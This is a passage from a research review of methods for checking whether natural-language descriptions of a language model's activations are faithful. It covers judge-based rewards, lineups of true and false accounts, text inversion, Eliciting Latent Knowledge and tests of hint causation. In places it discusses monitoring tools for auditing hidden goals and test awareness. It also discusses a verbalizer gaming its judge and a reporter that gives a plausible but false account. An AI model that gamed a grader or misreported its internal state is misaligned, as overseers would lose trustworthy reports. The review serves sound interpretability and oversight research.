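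to the reconstruction reward. A score of 9 therefore adds 0.0213, a 5 adds nothing, and a 1 subtracts 0.0213. These amounts are small, but the reconstruction rewards for competing descriptions of the same activation also differ little. Bazzani and Mossing chose the multiplier so that accuracy would account for about half of the variation in the total reward.

Using such a reward throughout training also caused vagueness in examples other than the Korean-language event. For a short music blurb, the ordinary NLA wrote of a "DIY indie music blog in Washington DC", while the NLA trained for accuracy wrote "Music listing involving release or artist context". The judge's instructions were that empty statements should earn almost nothing and wrong claims should be penalized heavily. Suppose a correct detail earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and a vague phrase earns 0. In Anthropic's NLA for Opus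 4.6, 28% of named entities were supported. At that rate, naming something earns 0.28 − 0.72 = −0.44 points on average, so the verbalizer does better by leaving the name out. Naming things would raise its score only if it were right more than half the time.

Some of this vagueness may be an improvement. If an activation records only that an event is at a university, "university setting" is a more faithful description than "Berkeley", which the verbalizer made up. But vagueness is harmful when the verbalizer also drops details it could have read correctly. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish the two cases because it would rise in both, so researchers also need to measure how informative the descriptions are.

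When the reward applied to only the last 50 iterations, Claude's rating of the descriptions' vagueness rose only from 3.2 to 3.6, and most other test scores did not fall noticeably. The exception was a test in which the researchers added a concept to the activations. The new descriptions mentioned that concept less often.

The warning from machine translation about training targets applies here. Claude Opus 4.8 provided the reward and also measured the improvement in accuracy. Its two tasks differed because the final evaluation split descriptions into separate claims instead of giving one overall score. But if Opus tends to accept a certain kind of wording, the verbalizer could have learned to use it, and both scores would have risen. Human raters or a judge from another company could check how much of the improvement was real.

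### Claims about the text and claims about the network

A judge that has the passage can check a claim such as "the text announces an event" against it. This is ordinary quality estimation, with the passage as the source. For a claim such as "the model suspects that the user is lying", the source is the activation, which the judge cannot read. Bazzani and Mossing therefore left such claims out of their reward, so the improvement they measured does not show whether those claims became more accurate.

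A judge that compares descriptions with the input text can penalise a faithful one. Suppose the target model misreads the greyhound passage and represents a horse race. "A horse race" would accurately describe the activation, but the judge would mark it as an error. The descriptions of an English-speaking user as Russian may be an actual example. They led researchers to a fault in the training data, but a judge with only the message could easily have called them inventions. An accuracy reward might then have trained the verbalizer to stop producing them. Auditors are especially interested in cases where a network has misunderstood its input, and a reward for matching the text makes the verbalizer less likely to report them.

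A judge can still reliably check what a description mentions. To study whether Opus 4.6 recognised safety tests, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a model to decide which descriptions referred to being tested. This judge agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions. That agreement shows that their counts are accurate, but not that the descriptions are true. The researchers counted a transcript as showing awareness if any of 50 sampled tokens had a description that mentioned testing, so sampling 200 tokens would have raised the figure without any change in Opus 4.6. The figures are therefore not probabilities, and the researchers use them only to compare one set of transcripts with another.

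To score claims about a network's processing, researchers need cases where they know the answer from some other source. For example, they can train a model to keep a particular word secret, or remove a hint and see whether the model's answer changes. They can then measure how often an oracle or NLA is right. Applying that accuracy to a new case assumes that the new case is similar, which is hard to check for the claims auditors care about most. An oracle with well-calibrated confidence about secret words may be badly calibrated about secret goals, and researchers can test it only on goals they already know about, mostly because they put them in the model.

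## Can a reader tell the true description from a close false one?

An auditor may have two incompatible accounts of a model and want to know which one its activations support. For the greyhound passage, suppose one account is that the dog started late and caught the field, and the other is that the dog led until the field caught it. The description "A dog race, with the dogs now level" is true, and it might be enough to rebuild the activation well, since few passages are about dog races. But it doesn't help the auditor choose, because it rules out neither account.

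Round trips don't test whether a reader can tell the true description from a close false one, because an NLA's training never requires a description to rule out a competing account. Auditors need descriptions that rule out such accounts because, as Denamganaï points out, asking whether an account is true amounts to choosing between it and its negation.

### Planted errors in translations

Machine translation researchers use *contrastive test sets* to check automatic scorers. Each item has a source text, a reference translation and two candidate translations, one of which contains an error that the other doesn't. The scorer passes if it scores the better candidate higher. *ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022) presents 36,476 such items, assembled for WMT's 2022 evaluation and covering 146 language pairs and 68 kinds of error. A 2023 follow-up with the same short title traces these test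 sets to WMT's 2021 evaluation and reports that the ACES set was used again in 2023.

Many of the errors are small. In one item, a freedom that "might" end becomes one that "will" end. In another, Oslo and Zurich are swapped, so a speaker visits each city in the wrong year. The hardest items also make the wrong answer look attractive. For example, a Spanish sentence names Michael Jackson, Prince and Madonna as influences on an album. The correct candidate rewords the whole sentence. The incorrect one copies the reference word for word but replaces Madonna with "Garza", so a scorer that counts shared words will choose it.

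Scorers can solve other items only by reading the source. The German "die Bäckerin" means a female baker, but the English reference has only "the baker", and the scorer must choose between "the female baker" and "the male baker". Amrhein and colleagues recommend that scorers give more weight to the source and less to overlap with the reference. The same problem arises with descriptions. If a judge can spot the false account from its wording, a correct choice gives no evidence about the description the judge was supposed to use.

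### Rivals made by shuffling

Planting an error requires a correct description to start from, and nobody has one for an activation. Shuffling avoids this problem by substituting a description of another activation, which will usually be wrong about this one. The shuffled baseline for labels works this way, but the substitute is usually wrong about nearly everything, so a description can beat it just by getting the subject right.

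Paradise, Gruber and Kalai (2025), in *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators*, propose another shuffling test, for translators whose source nobody understands. They split a recording into turns, have the translator handle each turn without seeing the others, and ask a language model whether the translated turns make more sense in their true order or shuffled. The score is the share of comparisons in which the model picks the true order, so guessing gives 0.5. A translator that invents fluent sentences should also score about 0.5, since nothing would make its turns fit together better in the true order.

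Paradise and colleagues imagine a young whale asking to dive. Its mother replies that they surfaced only ten breaths ago, and the young whale objects that it was fifty. These turns make little sense in another order. But if cows keep calling "I'm here. Where are you?", their calls make as much sense in any order, so even a perfect translation would score about 0.5. Four turns have 24 possible orders, 23 of them wrong, and the number grows so quickly that the researchers test only ten shuffled versions of each text. They show the judge each pair of true and shuffled versions twice, once with the true order first and once with it second, in case the judge favours a position. They tried the method on human languages with little training data and on ten invented languages, and found that its scores correlated highly with scores based on reference translations.

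The test needs a source that comes in ordered pieces, a translator that handles each piece separately, and a meaning that depends on the order. Activations meet the first two conditions, because a network produces one for each token and an NLA describes each one separately. The test can't be used on a single description, because there is nothing to shuffle. Paradise and colleagues note the same problem with image captions, but think the test could work for descriptions of video, which are similar to a series of token-by-token descriptions.

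Activations are less likely to meet the third condition. Neighbouring tokens usually share a theme, so many of their descriptions would be as interchangeable as the cows' calls. The latest word does change from token to token, and NLA descriptions often quote it. A judge could order the descriptions by those words alone, even if everything else in them were false.

A consistent error might also go undetected. *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (2022) proves, for a simplified model of language, that errors become rare as the language gets richer and the translator sees more of it. Intuitively, someone who always swaps "dog" and "cat" will eventually report a barking cat. But a verbalizer that turned every greyhound race into a horse race would rarely produce anything so odd, and its descriptions would make as much sense in order as accurate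 ones. Passing the shuffle test would show that the descriptions are not pure invention, but it wouldn't rule out a consistent error like this one.

### Lineups of true and false accounts

Denamganaï tested this directly with lineups, each containing one true account of a conversation and up to eight false ones. The conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of people's exchanges with a chatbot. The test used 96 conversations for Qwen2.5-7B and 93 for Gemma 3 12B, the two target models. For each conversation, the target model's released NLA described a single activation from the end of the assistant's last reply.

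Qwen2.5-7B wrote the true accounts from the conversations. Each account was one or two sentences about a single aspect of its conversation: the topic, the kind of exchange, what the user did, or what the assistant did. The same model then checked each account against its conversation, and Denamganaï dropped the 66 of 400 that failed.

Qwen made the rivals by changing one or two claims in each true account. For example, one rival changed a user's "reality-shifting" adventure to a "time-traveling" one. Denamganaï kept a rival only if it read fluently, kept most of the original's words, and introduced content words that appeared nowhere in the conversation. A judge that had read the conversation also had to prefer the true account in both orders, because the judge was biased towards the first account it read. When both accounts were true, it gave the first an average probability of 0.69. Asking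 the judge only whether the conversation supported a rival had worked badly, and it had accepted the time-traveling adventure.

Denamganaï made two other kinds of lineup. The first replaced the false edits with true accounts of other conversations, so a reader only had to pick the right conversation. The second kept the false edits but replaced the true account with a paraphrase, in case readers were recognising the original wording.

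Several readers judged the same lineups using different evidence. A large language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, read either the NLA description or the conversation and chose the account that followed from it. The NLA's reconstructor ranked the accounts by their similarity to either the activation rebuilt from the description, as in Denamganaï's test for private codes, or the real activation. A linear probe predicted a numerical summary of the conversation from the activation and ranked the accounts by how well they matched the prediction.

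### Measuring what the evidence adds

A reader's score is the share of rivals it ranks below the true account, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 on average, however many rivals there are. DeepSeek picks only one account. If it picks one of eight rivals, the true account ranks below that rival and ties with the other seven, so the score is 3.5/8, or about 0.44.

A score above 0.5 doesn't prove that the evidence helped, because editing can leave traces. If all the rivals share an odd phrase, a reader can guess that the account without it is the original. Denamganaï therefore gave each reader the same lineup with evidence from a different conversation, and used the result as the shuffled baseline. The gain is the share of the distance from this baseline to a perfect score that the right evidence covers:

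gain = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

If a reader scores 0.40 with the wrong evidence and 0.52 with the right evidence, the gain is (0.52 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40) = 0.12/0.60 = 20%. Someone who looked only at the 0.52 would think the reader was barely better than chance and miss the evidence's contribution. Looking only at the score with the right evidence can also lead someone to overestimate that contribution. With Qwen's descriptions, DeepSeek scored 0.615 against the close rivals, but it already scored 0.563 with the wrong evidence, so the gain was only 12%.

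These are the gains for Qwen:

| Reader | Evidence | Right conversation | Close rivals | Close rivals, true account paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Conversation | 95% | 100% | 92% |
| DeepSeek | Description | 73% | 12% | 12% |
| Reconstructor | Description | 58% | 18% | 2% |
| Reconstructor | Activation | 60% | 18% | 2% |
| Linear probe | Activation | 74% | 17% | 5% |

Readers with the description or the activation covered 58–74% of the distance when they had to pick the right conversation, but at most 18% when they had to reject close rivals. When the true account was paraphrased, the reconstructor's and the probe's gains were too small to distinguish from zero. DeepSeek's 12% gain was statistically significant with both the original wording and the paraphrase. It gained more, about 25%, from Gemma's descriptions, but that is only about a quarter of what it gained from the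 conversations.

Denamganaï argues that two accounts differing in one claim are nearly the same text, so a reconstructor will usually turn them into nearly the same activation. Accounts of different conversations differ in many places, so they are much easier to tell apart. This explanation is still a conjecture, but it fits the results for the reconstructor and Dingeto's finding that reversing one claim seldom changes the reconstruction much.

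### Where the missing detail went

DeepSeek was not ignoring the descriptions, since its score rose to 0.976 when Denamganaï added a nonsense word, "zorblax", to both the description and the true account. Denamganaï had kept only rivals that a judge could reject after reading the same conversation, which makes the near-perfect results with the conversations less impressive. But a small model trained to recognise whether one text follows from another also gained 63% from the conversations, and it had played no part in choosing the rivals, so the distinctions were fairly plain in the text.

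These details may not have been in the activation, however. A probe that predicted its summary perfectly would have gained 81% on the original accounts and 60% on the paraphrased ones, compared with the real probe's 17% and 5%. So the activation either held little of this detail or held it in a form that a simple probe could not read. Each description came from a single activation at the end of a whole conversation, and a faithful description might well leave out what kind of adventure the user wanted. A low gain therefore shows that the verbalizer's description is a poor basis for choosing between close accounts, but not that the verbalizer misreported the activation.

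The gains may be slightly overstated, because a description of the wrong conversation can make a reader more likely to choose a rival, which lowers the baseline. The lineups also cover only claims that can be judged true or false from the conversation, whereas Denamganaï's separate test with hints concerned the model's processing.

Other ways of putting activations into words did no better overall. Denamganaï prompted a released activation oracle for Gemma with "Describe this text." and passed its answers to DeepSeek, which gained 19% when the oracle read the same layer as the NLA and 8% when it read its default layer. Denamganaï didn't show the oracle the competing accounts, so it might have done better if asked about them directly. A judge compared the oracle's answers with the NLA's descriptions of the same activations and found that 71% of the concepts in the answers had no support in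 the descriptions, while 84% of the concepts in the descriptions had no support in the answers.

The *logit lens*, which lists the single tokens an activation most favours, gave DeepSeek gains of only 2% for Qwen and 7% for Gemma. Single tokens often can't separate similar ideas. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of "black", which fits both "black hole" and "black coffee". Their method proposes whole phrases and compares each with the activation. They tested it on prompts that hinted at a concept without naming it. When they made sure the right phrase was among the candidates, it ranked in the top ten for 80–99% of prompts, depending on the model, in at least one of the layers they searched. This suggests that activations contain more than a list of single tokens reveals. However, most of the competing words and phrases were not near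 misses.

### Questions about two similar texts

Lek and colleagues got more encouraging results by comparing descriptions of two similar real texts. They illustrate the idea with "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", which contain the same words but give opposite answers to "Who lent the book?" A judge answers the question about one text using either its own description or the other text's, called the *hard negative*. The measure is

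separation = ln(*p*(own) / *p*(other)),

where *p*(own) and *p*(other) are the probabilities that the judge gives to the correct answer with each description.

Suppose the correct answer is Alice. If the judge gives Alice a probability of 0.8 based on the text's own description and 0.2 based on the other description, the separation is ln 4, or about 1.39 nats. If both descriptions mention only that someone lent a book, the two probabilities are equal and the separation is 0.

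Lek and colleagues built 658 pairs from 12 datasets and followed their three retrained NLAs through training. The average separation rose from 0.6–1.1 nats after the warm start to 1.2–2.4 nats within a few hundred updates. Each pair gives opposite answers to one question, so these averages can be read as odds: the typical odds in favour of the right answer rose from between 2:1 and 3:1 to between 3:1 and 11:1. A few very confident answers can raise the average considerably, so the improvement on an ordinary pair may be smaller.

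They also compared both descriptions with no description at all. Most of the rise came from the hard negative misleading the judge more, while the benefit of the right description grew only from 0.19–0.29 nats to 0.31–0.49. More specific descriptions would produce this pattern, so it is less worrying than it sounds. A description that makes the judge surer that Bob lent the book in one text will also make it surer of the wrong answer when used for the other text. The log scale also makes the harm look larger than the benefit. Moving the right answer's probability from 0.5 to 0.8 gains ln 1.6, or 0.47 nats, while moving it from 0.5 to 0.2 loses ln 2.5, or 0.92 nats.

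### More specific, but still compatible with near misses

Lek's and Denamganaï's results are compatible because their false descriptions were not equally close to the true ones. Lek and colleagues paired similarly worded texts within datasets of 112 texts each, so even the closest match could differ in many ways. They then wrote a question about one difference. They did not create pairs by reversing sentences, despite the Alice and Bob example. Each hard negative also described a real activation, and reconstruction rewards telling real activations apart. Denamganaï's false descriptions differed from the truth in only one or two claims and did not have to match any conversation in the test.

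A description also has to mention the disputed detail. Suppose a description of the greyhound passage changes during training from "a sports report" to "a dog race with a late recovery". The new version distinguishes the passage from a football report and from most other dog races, so Lek's measure would rise. But neither version rules out a rival account that puts the recovery at the third bend instead of the second.

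Text length may matter too. Lek's texts include single sentences, such as the one about Jonn Hart's real name, while Denamganaï used one activation to check details of a whole conversation. Testing Lek's texts against false edits of them would help show how much of the difference comes from the rivals and how much from length.

For now, NLA descriptions are better evidence for choosing between broadly different accounts, such as medical advice and a role-play, than between accounts that differ in one fact. Longer training for reconstruction may not change this, since reconstruction scores stay the same when the words in a description swap meanings. Denamganaï suggests adding a reward for ranking true accounts above false ones. A verbalizer trained this way could learn the editing patterns of the model that wrote the false accounts, so researchers would need to test it on false accounts from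 a different source.

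## Does the description report the network's state or only the text it read?

A description can be correct without reporting anything the network did. Suppose a description of the greyhound passage mentions a mechanical hare, which racing greyhounds chase but the passage never mentions. The description would read the same whether the target model represented the hare or the verbalizer recovered the words "greyhound" and "trap" from the activation and added the hare from its own knowledge of dog racing.

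The hare example combines two ways a description can be correct without reporting the network's state. A verbalizer can recover the input text and work from that, which researchers call *text inversion*, or it can supply facts from its own training. Neither helps an auditor much, since an auditor usually has the text already and could ask any language model about it.

### Direct translators and human simulators

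Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a general form of this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's cameras will show. Its developers train a second system, the *reporter*, to answer questions from the AI's internal state, such as whether the diamond is still there. The reporter might become a *direct translator*, which puts what the AI knows into words, or a *human simulator*, which gives the answer a person watching the cameras would believe. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is still there.

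Training on checkable answers cannot distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator. Each training example needs a correct answer, which people can supply only where their own judgement is right. The translator and the simulator agree on those examples, so they have the same training loss. They differ only where people would be wrong, and nobody can label those cases correctly, so adding more checkable examples doesn't help. Training may well favour the simulator, because a language model can already answer questions about text.

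A verbalizer would act like the human simulator if it recovered the input text from the activations (text inversion) and then answered as a well-informed reader would. An NLA's warm start encourages this because it uses summaries that Claude wrote from the passages alone. Joint training then rewards reconstructing the activations rather than answering correctly, but Bazzani and Mossing point out that repeating the input word for word would satisfy that reward too. A reconstructor they trained on only the last 12 tokens of the text reached an FVE of 0.64. When they gave an NLA the activations of 12 consecutive tokens instead of one, the longest run it copied from the text grew from an average of about 3 tokens to 11.

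### What verbalizers add to the text

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) calls information *privileged* if it can be learned only by inspecting a model's internal states. The paper tests two ways of verbalizing activations. The first uses the question-answering training from *LatentQA* and gives the verbalizer the activations of every input token. The second, Patchscopes, inserts one activation into a copy of the target model, without additional training, and has the copy complete a prompt.

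They began with a test from earlier research, in which the verbalizer has to state a fact about something in the input, such as the currency of the United States. For comparison, they gave the same language model the text and the question but no activations. These are the average accuracies over six kinds of fact:

| Target model | LatentQA method | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
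| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

A verbalizer could therefore pass this test without any privileged information. That doesn't prove that the verbalizers worked this way, so Li and colleagues checked whether the activations held enough of the text for inversion. They trained a model on 8.8 million passages to turn activations back into text, then gave the recovered text to an ordinary Llama model. Llama averaged 0.64 when the text was recovered from every token's activation at one layer, compared with 0.61 for LatentQA on the same layer. The best average was about 0.3 when the text was recovered from a single activation, which is all that a standard NLA receives. Inversion can therefore account for all of LatentQA's performance, but only part of the performance of methods that read one token.

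### Facts that only the target model knows

To separate the target model's knowledge from the verbalizer's, Li and colleagues invented people and trained target models on their biographies. The dataset, PersonaQA, gives each person a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. In the original version, these fit the person's name, so a reader could often guess them. A shuffled version breaks that link. In a third version, called Fantasy, the names and the answers are both made up. The verbalizers trained on none of this. Their accuracies, averaged over the six attributes for Llama, were:

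| Version | LatentQA method | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Shuffled | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Fantasy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Li and colleagues confirmed that the target model had learned the Fantasy facts, yet neither method recovered a single one. In the shuffled version, the verbalizer's answers fitted the original attributes better than the ones the target model had learned. If the target had learned that someone called Hiroshi came from Brazil, for example, the verbalizer would be more likely to answer "Japan". (Patchscopes' 0.12 comes mostly from sports and board games. It produces one output per layer and counts as right if any of them contains the answer, so it can succeed by luck when there are few plausible answers.)

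They then trained the verbalizer on a larger set of Fantasy facts and tested it on two target models, one that had learned the facts and one that had not. The LatentQA method averaged 0.24 with the first model and 0.27 with the second, while Patchscopes averaged 0.35 and 0.37. A faithful verbalizer should have scored zero with the second model, but both methods did about as well as with the first. The comparison is rough because each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so guessing would sometimes succeed.

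Another possible explanation for the failure on Fantasy facts is that the activations held little information about a person's favourite drink. A linear probe averaged only 0.25 on the target that had learned these facts. That would explain why a verbalizer couldn't identify the drink, but a faithful one still wouldn't have named any. Li and colleagues also tested only models with 8 billion parameters, and they didn't test NLAs.

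The same danger applies to NLAs, whose verbalizers begin as copies of the target model. While the two models encode the same facts, a fact the verbalizer supplies will usually be in the target too, so the substitution goes unnoticed. The substitution matters when the models differ, such as after the target is fine-tuned. Li and colleagues suggest testing on inputs to which the two models give different answers, and checking whether the target's activations change the verbalizer's answer.

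Verbalizers can sometimes report what only the target has learned. In the secret-word game, activation oracles named words that the target had learned through fine-tuning and that never appeared in the conversation. Those were common English words, and the target was giving hints about them at the time. A made-up food that the verbalizer has never encountered is probably much harder to name.

### Making the recovered text visible

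Text inversion also makes activation oracles hard to evaluate. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to write questions that an oracle could not answer through text inversion. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read a target model's written reasoning, split it in two, and ask something about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the target model's activations on that text. For example, if the first part ends just before the model notices a mistake, the question might be what the model is about to reconsider.

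Training on these questions instead of the LatentQA ones raised an oracle's score on their new benchmark, AObench, from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. Other changes, including using activations from more layers, raised it to 0.435. In one AObench task, the oracle had to explain why Qwen3-8B was about to backtrack. Their original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 when given the last token's activation and 2.10 when given activations from the last 50 tokens. The second score was higher than Qwen3-8B's own when it was asked the same question with the full text.

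That comparison favours the oracle, but 2.10 is still a poor score, and a stronger model might do better from the text. Sonnet also had to predict which questions the text wouldn't answer. An oracle could learn how such reasoning usually continues without reading the target's plans. Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that in many settings someone could get the same insight by reading the model's written reasoning.

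*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) instead makes inversion an explicit step. In its method, AVPO, an inverter first reconstructs the source text from an activation. A separate model then answers questions from the reconstruction, without access to the activation or the source. If an ordinary oracle names the wrong host for an awards ceremony, a reader can't tell whether the activation lacked the right name or the oracle lost it while answering. With AVPO, the reader can look for the name in the reconstruction. If it is missing, the activation may still hold it, because the inverter may have failed to extract it.

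AVPO trains the inverter to prefer reconstructions that support correct answers about the text's gist and details and that contain the right names and numbers. On short texts read by Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 0.608, compared with 0.423 for an activation oracle and 0.492 for the best earlier method. With the smaller Qwen3-4B as the inverter, it scored 0.624. Some of this improvement may be an artefact, because Qwen3-32B both supplied the training rewards and graded the final answers. Repetition also increased during training, and by the fourth round at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats in 28% of Llama's reconstructions and 37% of Qwen's.

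Zhao and colleagues present AVPO as a more faithful verbalizer, and it is more faithful to the text the network read. But if a system that only recovers text can outscore the oracles, a high score on such questions is not evidence that an oracle reports anything beyond that text.

### The transcript as a ceiling

Denamganaï proves that when the text settles whether a claim is true, a description of an activation can't add anything to the text. Let *Y* be whether the claim is true, *T* the text up to the chosen token, *h* the activation and *Z* the description. The activation depends on the claim only through the text, and the description depends on it only through the activation. Information can be lost at each step but not gained, so

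I(*Y*; *Z*) ≤ I(*Y*; *h*) ≤ I(*Y*; *T*) = H(*Y*),

where I(*Y*; *T*) is how much the text reveals about *Y*, in bits, and H(*Y*) is how uncertain *Y* was at the start. If half the passages in a collection describe dog races, then H(*Y*) is 1 bit for the claim "this is a dog race". Reading the passage supplies the whole bit, which leaves nothing for the description to add. Near-perfect accuracy on such claims, which include everything in the lineups of true and false accounts, would therefore not show that a verbalizer is useful.

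Whether a claim about processing is true also depends on the network's weights. Someone who knew the weights and could calculate their effects could work out every activation from the text. An auditor doesn't know what the network has learned, and the activations carry some of that information. If two models produce the same harmless transcript but only one has a hidden goal, their activations may still differ.

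### Intermediate steps

Some claims seem to describe a network's processing but can largely be inferred from the text. A network often has to work out something that appears in neither its input nor its output. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* gives the example of "(3 + 4) * 2", where the natural method is to compute 7 first. Camila Blank and colleagues (2026) built WorkspaceBench to test whether verbalizers report such steps.

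Denamganaï describes a prompt that asks Qwen3.6-27B for the chemical symbol of the element with atomic number 26. The answer is "Fe", and the verbalizer should report the intermediate step, "iron". Blank and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly more than 80% of the time without written reasoning, and only if neither the prompt nor the answer named the intermediate step. NLA descriptions included much of what they were looking for, but nearly every one also contained a claim that the surrounding text contradicted.

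A description that mentions iron is consistent with direct translation, but a verbalizer that recovered the prompt could work out the element on its own. Blank and colleagues inferred many of the expected steps from the prompts alone, and a language model that read only the prompt was a strong competitor. A case where the target makes a mistake would be more revealing. If the target answered "Co" because it mistook element 26 for cobalt, the verbalizer's own knowledge of chemistry would not easily explain a description that mentioned cobalt.

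### Did a hint cause the answer?

Denamganaï's hint experiment tested whether a hint caused the model's answer, which the transcript alone does not settle. Qwen2.5-7B answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter, with and without a hint. The hint might be a professor's opinion, an answer in the question's metadata, a glimpse of the grading code, or an answer obtained through unauthorised access. In one example, the model answers B without a hint. It switches to D when the professor favours D, so the hint caused that answer, but it stays with B when the professor favours B, so that hint changed nothing. Both transcripts show a hint followed by the hinted letter, so the two cases can only be distinguished by comparing them with the run without a hint.

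A reader that knows the correct answers could score well without using the network's internal state, by calling the hint the cause of the model's answer whenever the hint was wrong. This shortcut works because hints that changed the answer always pointed to a wrong option, while the others pointed to the model's own choice, which was often right. It scored 0.82 on one benchmark, where guessing scores 0.5. Denamganaï therefore also scored readers on subsets containing only wrong hints, on which the shortcut scored exactly 0.5.

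A linear probe trained on labelled cases scored 0.73 and 0.72 on the two benchmarks for Qwen, and 0.87 and 0.76 for Gemma 3 12B. On the questions that Qwen got wrong without a hint, where knowing the answers doesn't help, the probe scored 0.84 on the first benchmark. But none of the descriptions for either model mentioned a hint. Readers using the descriptions got at most 8% of the way from the shuffled baseline to a perfect score, and the logit lens and an activation oracle did no better.

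The probe could have used the model's certainty, which is probably higher when a hint agrees with the model's own answer, so its success doesn't mean that the activation contained the thought "the hint decided this". Denamganaï also read only the activation just before the answer letter, so descriptions at other tokens might have mentioned the hint. Still, the descriptions omitted information that was in the activation but not in the transcript. Sood found the same gap when testing whether a statement about other people's choices had swayed a model.

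Bazzani and Mossing ran a harder version of this test. They gave Qwen3-8B a prompt containing 30 questions with the correct options marked by a black square, then one with a wrong option marked. They counted Qwen as misled by the mark if it chose the marked option but answered correctly without the mark, and as simply mistaken if it gave the same wrong answer both times. They collected 438 cases of each kind, matched for difficulty, and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to distinguish the two kinds using NLA descriptions of the activations at the last black square. Giving the NLA additional activations from more layers and earlier tokens didn't improve the scores.

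Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used a similar-looking test, in which the descriptions had to reveal whether the squares marked right or wrong answers. That is a fact about the text, so a description could pass by text inversion. The newer test measures whether the descriptions reveal what Qwen would have done without the mark. Scores on it levelled off early in training, perhaps because activations contain little information about what Qwen would have done. However, Denamganaï's probe results show that activations can contain some of this information, at least in other models and at another token.

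### Predicting the effect of an edit

Planted hints are a narrow test because researchers know in advance what the cause might be. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for causes of odd behaviour in ordinary conversations. Their system, CHIVE, uses an AI investigator to find surprising responses, edit the prompt and measure how often the behaviour recurs. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, showing that the original names had caused it.

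They then gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit and asked whether the edit would change the frequency of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. The correct answer was yes for edits that had changed it by at least 50 points and no for edits that had changed it by at most 15. Opus had either the transcript alone or also one of three tools: an activation oracle, an NLA or the labelled features of a sparse autoencoder.

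None of the tools helped. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, they changed Opus's score by −0.012 to +0.004, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and no change was distinguishable from zero. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B, with predictors from OpenAI and Google, and after another Claude model refined the instructions overnight.

The tools influenced Opus, but the cases where they misled it offset those where they helped. The NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, which Opus could already see in the transcript, but they explicitly connected the two for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. In the function example, this would be like mentioning the parameter names and the mistaken range without stating that one led to the other.

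This evidence has limits. Nobody knows how well a perfect tool would have done, since some effects may be unpredictable without running the experiment. The tools could only read activations, because changing activations would have come close to running the experiment. And CHIVE covers causes that can be removed from a prompt, whereas auditors often want to know about causes they can't remove, such as a model's suspicions or goals.

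Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict their own behaviour from these experiments. The predictions improved considerably, even on new kinds of prompts. But when Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B trained on data about each other, each predicted the other as well as it predicted itself. As with the diamond, training on checkable answers produced accurate reports, with no sign that the models used information about their own states to produce them.

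### Evidence that descriptions add something

The best evidence for privileged information comes from cases where the text stays the same and the state changes. Bazzani and Mossing added directions for 58 concepts to Qwen3-8B's activations while it read unrelated documents, and NLA descriptions often mentioned the added concept. The documents did not contain the concept, so it could not have come from recovering their text. However, adding a concept may make the activation resemble that of a model reading about the concept, and a verbalizer could then reconstruct text that was never there. The result shows that descriptions change with the state, but they may still present everything in it as something the model read.

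Descriptions can also make information easier to use. For example, Qwen3-8B inferred facts about authors better from descriptions than from the authors' own writing. This is consistent with the ceiling, which limits how much information a description contains, not how easily a reader can use it. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better with the text alone than Qwen did with the descriptions, so an auditor with a stronger model wouldn't have needed them. Bazzani and Mossing expect such tests to work only for models of roughly Qwen3-8B's ability.

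The audits by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, in which agents found a model's hidden motive without its training data, are closer to real use. The NLA's training did not include that data either, and an ordinary reader of the transcripts would have had much less evidence. The verbalizer's own weights may have contained information about the motive, if it started as a copy of the altered model, as their usual recipe requires. This hardly matters for finding a hidden motive, because the information still came from the model under audit, but it would matter for a claim that the motive was active at a particular token.

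Karvonen and colleagues offer a reason why NLAs succeed here but not with CHIVE. Narrow fine-tuning leaves unusual content in the activations, so an agent can look for ideas that appear in the descriptions but not in the prompt. Some feature of the prompt usually causes ordinary behaviour, and mentioning that feature in a description doesn't make it stand out.

They also question how much NLAs contributed to Anthropic's published case studies. They described four of the behaviours, but not the causes, to two older Claude models and asked for five possible explanations. The cause Anthropic had found was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts for every behaviour. For the model that answered English messages in Russian, Claude Opus 4.1 included the faulty training data in its first three guesses every time, and Opus 4.5 did so in six attempts out of ten. The people who described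 the behaviours knew the causes, so their wording may have helped. A list of guesses also doesn't show which one is right, whereas the NLA descriptions gave the researchers a reason to check the training data, because they almost never mentioned any foreign language except Russian.

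## Does editing the description change what the network does?

If a description of an internal state is true, it should help predict what happens when that state changes. Researchers can test this by changing the state and running the network again. Suppose a description of the greyhound passage states that the target model is about to name the greyhound as the winner. A researcher could alter the activation to represent a whippet instead and let the model continue. The description passes the test if the model then names the whippet.

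Ordinary translation has no equivalent of this test. A translator who is unsure whether "his proposal" means Ravi's or Mohan's can ask the author, but cannot change what the author was thinking and see whether the sentence changes.

### Replacing Texas with California

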